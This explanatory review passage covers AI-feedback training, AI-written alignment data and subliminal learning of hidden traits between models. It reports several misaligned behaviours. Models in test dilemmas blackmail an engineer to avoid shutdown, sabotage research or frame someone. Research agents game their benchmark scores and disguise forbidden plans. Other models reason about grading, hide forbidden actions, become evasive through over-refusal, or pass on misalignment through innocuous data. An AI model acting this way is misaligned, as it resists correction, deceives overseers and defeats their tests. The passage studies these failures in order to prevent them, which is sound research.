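3. *AI preference labels.* The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model without further training, reads both answers and a principle for comparing them, and chooses A or B. Its probabilities for A and B become the label, so a label can be 70/30 instead of all or nothing.
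4. *Reward model and reinforcement learning.* The reward model trains on the AI's comparisons for harmlessness and on people's comparisons for helpfulness. Its scores then guide the reinforcement learning.

| Step | What people supply | What comes from the models' pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | 16 principles, worked examples, 42,496 of the harmful prompts | What is harmful about an answer and how to rewrite it |
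| Supervised fine-tuning | 135,296 ordinary requests and, through the helpful chatbot, earlier labels of helpfulness | The content of the revised answers |
| AI preference labels | 16 principles and worked examples | Which answer fits the principle better |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness | 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness |

The principles contain very little information. One of them, about 145 characters long, is an instruction to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. English text holds roughly one bit per character, so 16 principles of that length contain about 2,300 bits, compared with up to 135,296 bits in the human choices. The principles also don't include a description of what a wise or ethical person would say, which the feedback model learned from human writing during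 pretraining. Most of the information about harmlessness was therefore already latent in the model, and the principles determined which part of it was used. Bai and colleagues note that because there are so few bits, they deserve careful study.

The critiques seem to matter less than the step's name suggests. Many were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still less harmful than the original answers. Large models revised about equally well without writing a critique first.

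Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. But the people who wrote the older labels had often rewarded evasive replies, while Bai and colleagues told the new evaluators to prefer answers that explained their objections. So part of the advantage reflects a change in what the developers asked for.

Overtrained models became harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers to harmful prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

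### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, directly compared AI feedback with human feedback, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge pairs of answers that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, used each to train the smallest version of PaLM 2, and asked people to evaluate the results. The first two columns show how often evaluators preferred the trained model to one that had only supervised fine-tuning, and the last shows the share of answers they considered harmless.

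| Feedback | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | – | 64% |
| Human | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Large PaLM 2 | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Smallest PaLM 2 | 68% | – | – |
| Smallest PaLM 2, scoring answers directly without a reward model | 74% | 66% | – |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, the difference between human feedback and the large model's feedback was too small to distinguish from noise. AI feedback was clearly better on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

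In the helpful-dialogue test with direct scoring, the judge was the student model before training. Only the prompts and scoring instructions came from outside, so this gain also drew on knowledge latent in the model.

The large judge agreed with the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, and the smallest judge on only 62.7%. If the errors are random, each label from the large judge provides about 0.24 bits of information on the human choice, and each label from the smallest provides about 0.05. Yet the students trained using the two judges' labels did almost equally well, because a reward model learns from a whole dataset of labels and random errors largely cancel.

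People who label such summaries agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time. Comparing the judge's 78% with that range favors the judge, because Lee and colleagues had removed the summary pairs on which the human rater was unsure, and those are the hardest to get right. On the dialogue datasets, the judge's best agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

Predicting an individual's taste is harder. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. The model averaged 61.6% accuracy and did better than chance for 79.2% of buyers. The paper concludes that this accuracy is too low to replace human evaluation. A judge with similar accuracy was good enough to train Lee and colleagues' summariser, but there the errors could cancel out across many people's choices.

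### How much of the gain comes from a stronger model?

Most of the students in these comparisons had a stronger judge, so the gain could be ordinary distillation. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility. Many open chatbots at the time had learned from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from comparisons made by the stronger GPT-4. The team kept the prompts fixed and changed which model wrote the answers. In the feedback runs, the student learned from written answers on 10% of the prompts and from comparisons on the other 90%.

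For models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, further training on GPT-4's feedback raised most win rates by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Much of the benefit credited to feedback therefore came from using a stronger model, which could have helped at least as much by writing the answers.

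Sharma and colleagues illustrate one likely reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Ranking the student's own answers improves the student, but those answers, whether ranked or filtered, rarely include any as good as the teacher's typical answer.

GPT-4 was also the evaluator, so students that had copied its writing may have scored well partly because they sounded like it. But GPT-4 also gave the feedback, so its evaluations should have favoured the students trained on that feedback too. The experiment covers only instruction-following in models from early 2024.

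The researchers warn against applying the result to human feedback. Writing a detailed answer to every question is hard work, but a person who would not write one can still recognise a good one. A language model can use more compute to read and compare two long answers than to write one.

### Why values are harder to check than mathematics

A proof checker returns the same verdict regardless of the proof's author or style. The closest thing to such a check for values is human opinion, which varies. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of human preferences. Votes from general chatbot arenas, where users choose between two models' answers, did not favour politeness as the other collections did, and barely favoured less harmful answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found inconsistency even within one kind of annotator. Ratings of two answers contradicted direct choices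 between them in 60% of comparisons, among both human and AI annotators.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and human ones. By this definition, a developer can't measure an AI judge's bias without deciding whose preferences count and collecting some of them.

Reinforcement learning can turn a judge's slight bias into a strong bias in the model. Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often and equally well, but the judge prefers the long one 60% of the time. The reward model fits this with a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the formula above multiplies the odds of a long answer by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, so about 98% of the answers end up long.

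| How often the judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers | Long answers after training, β = 1 | Long answers after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |

A judge that chooses at random between equally good answers belongs in the first row, however often it contradicts itself. For example, Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 answers against lists of requirements, 16 times each, and all 16 scorings matched for only 24% of the answers. Training with this judge still produced a model that followed instructions well on new kinds of tasks, because the judge's errors had no consistent direction.

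Li and colleagues' mathematics judge had the opposite problem. It learned to reward length and style, and its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving. They could detect this because mathematics problems have right answers. A judge of kindness or honesty could develop the same fault, and the rising reward would look like improvement if there were no human labels to test the judge against.

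Some biases are easy to detect and correct. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers influenced judges, especially small ones, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a slight preference for the first answer in GPT-4.1 nano and counted a pair as a tie when the verdict changed with the order.

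Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. It also affects people's judgments. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, both human and AI feedback made the models write more. After a correction for length, both kinds of model still beat the baseline on the main tasks, but neither showed a meaningful improvement on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences.

Language models acting as judges also tend to favour writing like their own. Goel and colleagues found that they give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to theirs. Using several judges only partly fixes this, because different models share many of their errors.

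More training on a biased reward makes the model's bias worse, much as repeated filtering moves a student towards the verifier's beliefs in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*.

### From labelling answers to running the training

AI feedback now covers much more than choosing between two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it spread to evaluation and rubric-based rewards, in which a judge model scores an answer against written criteria when no automatic check is available. By 2026, Anthropic was also testing models that design the alignment training.

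In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers.

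For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and combined the shares with a geometric mean. A method that achieves 80%, 80% and 10% on three benchmarks gets 40%, while the ordinary average would be 57%, so an agent gains little by neglecting one of them. In a separate test, agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not find a method that generalised.

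For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. About three-quarters of the proposed methods used text written by the model being trained, so the benchmarks supplied much of the outside signal.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these ideas addressed. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. In a fairer test of human guidance, Chen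 and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the monitoring, so it may have missed tricks that it would not recognise as cheating.

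In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65% on Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, whereas the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. However, Petri scores also guided the search and covered only the same ten failures, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave in other situations.

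A model can also learn to reason about how its responses will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "verbalized metagaming" when the reasoning is written out. A model that reasons this way might behave well in an audit but differently elsewhere. The card acknowledges that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

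### Ninety-two research proposals

The automated researchers did not have to know in advance which method would work, because they could check the benchmark results afterwards. In the same month, August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge research without such results. For each question, a model reads two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred.

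Getting reliable human labels was difficult. Researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion, barely better than chance, and 68% afterwards for the preferences they felt sure about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised the estimated agreement to 77% for the final 92 pairs.

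The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. It does suggest that this kind of judgment has improved much less than their other abilities.

Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. On 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which were better.

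Most feedback on values resembles *TASTE* more than the benchmark experiments, because nobody can run a test to see which of two answers was wiser. But recognising an openly harmful answer is much easier than comparing research plans, which helps explain why AI labels worked so well in *Constitutional AI*.

### The case for AI feedback, and where human labels add most

Supporters of AI feedback point first to its scale. A judge model can label hundreds of thousands of pairs, and if developers change the goal, they can relabel everything without hiring anyone. The model also applies the same written standard to each pair, although verdicts can still vary, as Li and colleagues' 24% figure shows.

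Bai and colleagues' strongest argument is that people can read the principles. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can summarise their combined effect. People can criticise a list of 16 principles, and the team could respond to the models' overreaction by rewriting a few sentences. But the standard also depends on how the judge interprets words like "ethical", which depends on its pretraining, and nobody can read that in the same way.

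Human labels are therefore especially useful for checking the judge. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and people label 1,000 of the same pairs. If the judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of those 1,000 pairs and people do in 55%, the judge's bias towards length is about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the judge and people disagree on a quarter of the pairs. A developer can then correct the other 99,000 labels for length, but this method works only for biases that someone has thought to look for. A statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Lee and colleagues gained nothing over human feedback alone when they combined the two kinds of label, but they thought other ways of combining them might work.

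People also have information that a judge model lacks, such as what they want or how advice worked out for them. Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgments of trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased model could do serious harm. *TASTE* found that people's labels on difficult questions became much more reliable after they discussed their disagreements, so a few carefully considered labels may be more useful than many quick ones.

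## AI-written demonstrations and documents in alignment training

An AI judge can only rank or score answers that some model has already written. To teach behaviour that the student rarely shows, developers have a model write the training examples. These may be conversations with reasoning and a good answer, or articles and stories. The outside signal is usually a specification, a document describing how the student should behave. The student has to follow it later without seeing it in the prompt, so training must store its content in the parameters.

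### A specification that disappears from the prompt

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for o1 and related models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

1. *Helpfulness.* OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. *Answers with the specification in view.* Each safety prompt has a category. A program puts the policy text for that category into the system prompt, the standing instructions above a conversation. The model then writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
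3. *Filtering.* A reward model that also has the policy scores the results, and only the good ones go into the training set.
4. *Fine-tuning without the specification.* The program deletes the policy from the prompts, and the model trains on the bare prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
5. *Reinforcement learning.* The same reward model, still with the policy in view, scores the student's new attempts.

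If s is the policy text, the training examples follow a distribution proportional to π(y|x,s)·a(x,y). These examples can change the model systematically because the generator sees s, while the student must learn to produce y from x alone. Suppose the model refuses a certain kind of request 40% of the time without the policy and 95% of the time with it. The KL divergence between these two distributions is about 1 bit per prompt, and fine-tuning reduces it by moving the student's refusal rate towards 95%.

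In OpenAI's example, a user sends a request in a simple letter-shifting cipher and asks for a reply that does not reveal the decoded message. The model decodes it, finds a question about taking payments that the police cannot trace, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Its parameters already contained the ability to read the cipher and the knowledge that the request is suspicious.

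The policy text is new to the model being trained, including choices it could not work out by reasoning, such as exactly where OpenAI draws the line between answering, refusing and giving a safe partial answer. The link between prompts and policies is also partly new, because category labels determine which policy is used during data generation, but the trained model has to recall the right one unaided. By the earlier estimate of one bit per character, a policy of 5,000 characters holds only about 5,000 bits. The generated examples restate and apply that information in different forms, which helps the model learn it, much as rewritten documents help a student learn facts.

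OpenAI contrasts deliberative alignment with Constitutional AI, in which the principles shape the training labels but the model never learns their text. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since Constitutional AI also trains on answers that a model revised using a principle. Deliberative alignment adds training on reasoning that cites the rules.

OpenAI reports that o1 improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look suspicious, two goals that usually conflict. It outperformed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a range of safety tests, and the gains carried over to unfamiliar situations. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 also differs from the other models in its ability to reason at length. The same reward model filters the data and later supplies the reward, so if it misapplies a policy, both stages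 train the same error into o1.

### Which demonstrations carry over

Anthropic's experience shows how much the content of the examples matters. In 2025, the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they trained this behaviour out of Claude.

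They mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model acts on its own with tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI, much of it from science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

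Their main test averages results from three scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. To lower this rate, the team first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios. An AI judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the harmful option. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

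The team then generated the answers with added instructions, such as acting openly and leaving important decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted in both datasets, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new one. Training on the new dataset lowered the rate to about 3%.

In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude leaves that decision to the people responsible and suggests ways to speed up approval.

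| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 0–1% |

The advice data matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the text. The difference was larger in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score and training on cases like the test brought no improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on such cases can make things worse in practice, because the problem remains but developers lose a test that would have revealed it.

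In the last step of the advice pipeline, Claude rereads each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrites the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Advice about other people's dilemmas therefore did little by itself, even though it differed from the test. The answers also had to be good, and the extra pass over the same specification made them good enough.

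Reasons may help because an action alone fits many rules. A refusal to blackmail an engineer fits "never blackmail anyone", "be careful when an email mentions a shutdown", and "accept legitimate decisions even if they frustrate your goal". Only the last rule is relevant to sabotage or the power grid, and the student can learn from a written explanation which rule applies. Kutasov and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

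### Teaching character through documents

The team also tried training a base model on AI-written documents before any chat training. Some imitated blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. Others were stories that narrate the thoughts of AI characters who behave well, often in ordinary difficult conversations. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. To keep the collection varied, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, then drafted and rewrote documents of each subtype.

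Training on a large mixture of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks added to the improvement. The same content rewritten as questions and answers taught the model less about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to picking up facts from documents, whereas chat training may teach the assistant to make up answers about itself.

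The model didn't fully adopt the point of view in the documents as its own. After training, it answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

Released models show a similar contrast between narrow and broad training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison supports the experiments' results but isn't a controlled test.

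### Evidence that alignment training stays narrow

OpenAI got a much weaker result from documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes the company's experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, its small reasoning model. After pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) about AI systems that choose the right action in a dilemma. A second copy trained on the same number of documents about systems that choose the wrong action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

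On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two copies with extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy without them. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. When the models acted as agents with tools, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model.

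OpenAI and Anthropic both used over 300 million tokens, so the quantity of text cannot explain why their results differ. But OpenAI's documents all described a choice between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's explained a whole character and its reasons. Anthropic also followed the documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The results do agree on blackmail, the only conversational test on which OpenAI's good documents clearly beat its bad ones.

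Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic warns more generally, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also cites incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*. Its 10,000 correct demonstrations barely helped, even on a test that closely resembled them, and the successful dataset came after many unsuccessful variants. The agents that Chen and colleagues used also found methods that generalised, but they too picked the best of many attempts. So training can generalise well, but a developer can't assume it will just because every example is correct.

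Narrow training can also have broad effects. Citing earlier work, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become misaligned in general. They study a stranger case, in which a student model acquires a trait from training examples that have no visible connection to it.

### A fondness for owls, passed on through numbers

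Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues thousands of short number sequences, and a program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining sequences without the system prompt. The student often gives the answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

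How often a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When training could change all the parameters freely, the student answered "cat" 3% of the time. The figure rose to 87% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources and limits each weight matrix to a simple correction. Penalizing large parameter changes and training on more distinct sequences also strengthened the effect.

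Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions can help a student pick up the teacher's preference, because the restrictions favour simple solutions. On their account, adopting the preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than learning many separate patterns.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA sizes and vanished when all parameters were trained, without LoRA. But the peak disappeared when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size. With enough data, the preference also passed to students trained without LoRA.

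Nief and colleagues also trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 98% of its answers, but this fell to 1% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen, its real name. An audit that used only the Qwen prompt would probably have missed the trait.

### Why a shared starting point matters

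A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how training on numbers can transmit a preference for owls. The model's number output is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. The teacher and student both start with a = b = 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 2, so its number output also rises to 2. The student is then trained only to match that output. Both parameters affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at a = b = 1, which gives the student half the teacher's preference for owls.

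If a student model's number output is a − b instead, training it to output 2 leads to a = 1 and b = −1, so the same data would reduce its preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for small training steps. Let Δ be the change in parameters that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error as the loss and η as the learning rate, the student's first step is ηJᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

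η·Δᵀ·JᵀJ·Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The proof covers only the overall direction of the student's movement, so it does not guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the argument to longer training and test it on a small network. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student trains on random noise to match extra outputs of the teacher that play no part in the task. A student that starts from the teacher's initial parameters then recognises 75% of real digits, while one that starts from different parameters recognises 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

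In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) find that a student language model learns a shift in its internal activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a nearly constant direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. The direction affects talk about animals in an understandable way, but its effect on numbers is peculiar to the model, which would explain why a different model usually can't pick up the trait.

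In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the shared starting point matters. They used small Pythia models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers generated by an unbiased model. The last column covers only the students that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in preference (points) |
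|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |

A shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Some of the cross-model results required training for so long that the students' general language ability declined.

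### Why reading the data is not enough

Subliminal learning stays within the information limit. The teacher already had the trait from its instruction or earlier training, and the student receives part of it through the data. The trait can get past the filter because the filter removes only what a person or a judge model can recognise.

Suppose a teacher model's preference for owls raises the frequency of one number in its output from 1% to 1.1%. No single sequence would look odd, but in 250,000 numbers, that number would appear about 2,750 times instead of 2,500, a difference of five standard deviations. Tang and colleagues found that frequencies alone can be enough to pass on a preference. When they replaced all the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched its frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. Students from another model family, OLMo,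 acquired only 5% to 36%. Earlier research found that the order of the numbers matters in larger chat models.

Ordinary text can transmit preferences too. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. A judge model that knows the target removes even subtle references to it, yet students still acquire the preference, including students from other model families. Later researchers showed that people and models can often spot traces of the preference in the remaining text, so the transfer occurs partly because the filter misses them.

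A teacher model can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones such as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misalignment passed from teacher to student.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that most demonstrations of subliminal learning used tens of thousands of examples, but that is a normal amount for a training pipeline. Transfer needs far less text in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. Tang and colleagues reused a few hundred texts and got about 90% of the transfer they got with 20,000. A preference for bears also passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer came from the teacher's raised probabilities for animal names, even though those names never appear in the text.

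### Checks on generated alignment data

A generator's own behaviour is worth checking before it writes any training data. Anthropic built the advice dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour in question. This precaution matters most when a model writes data for itself or a closely related model, as Claude does here, because hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base model.

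Behavioural tests of the generator can still fail to show how much of a preference it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers the same preference through documents that placed it either at the beginning or at the end. The two kinds of teacher seemed about equally biased but passed on very different amounts of the bias. Developers therefore need records of which model wrote each example, what instructions it was given, and what it had been trained on. If a trait turns up later, developers can also use these records to identify which data to remove.

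Using generators from different model families should weaken signals that only a closely related model can pick up. This is an inference from the transfer results more than a tested defence, and it won't remove preferences that are faintly visible in the text or errors that many models share. Paraphrasing can also help, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) lists it among the small changes that destroy the signal. But the paraphrasing model must not have the trait, because Blank and colleagues found that a biased teacher transmits its preference through paraphrases, as it does through the numbers it generates.

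Audits should use situations unlike the training data, and developers should reserve some of these for audits rather than use them to search for better training methods. Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment suggests varying the system prompt as well. The form of the question can also affect the result. When asked directly for their favourite animal, many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", which would be scored as no transfer, but they mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story.

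A written specification gives people something stable to compare the generated data with. If each new model instead worked from its predecessor's examples, small misreadings could build up, as they did with the judge that trained on its own verdicts. The specification is no longer purely human work, since *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. But people can still read and change the document, unlike a preference spread across thousands of number sequences.
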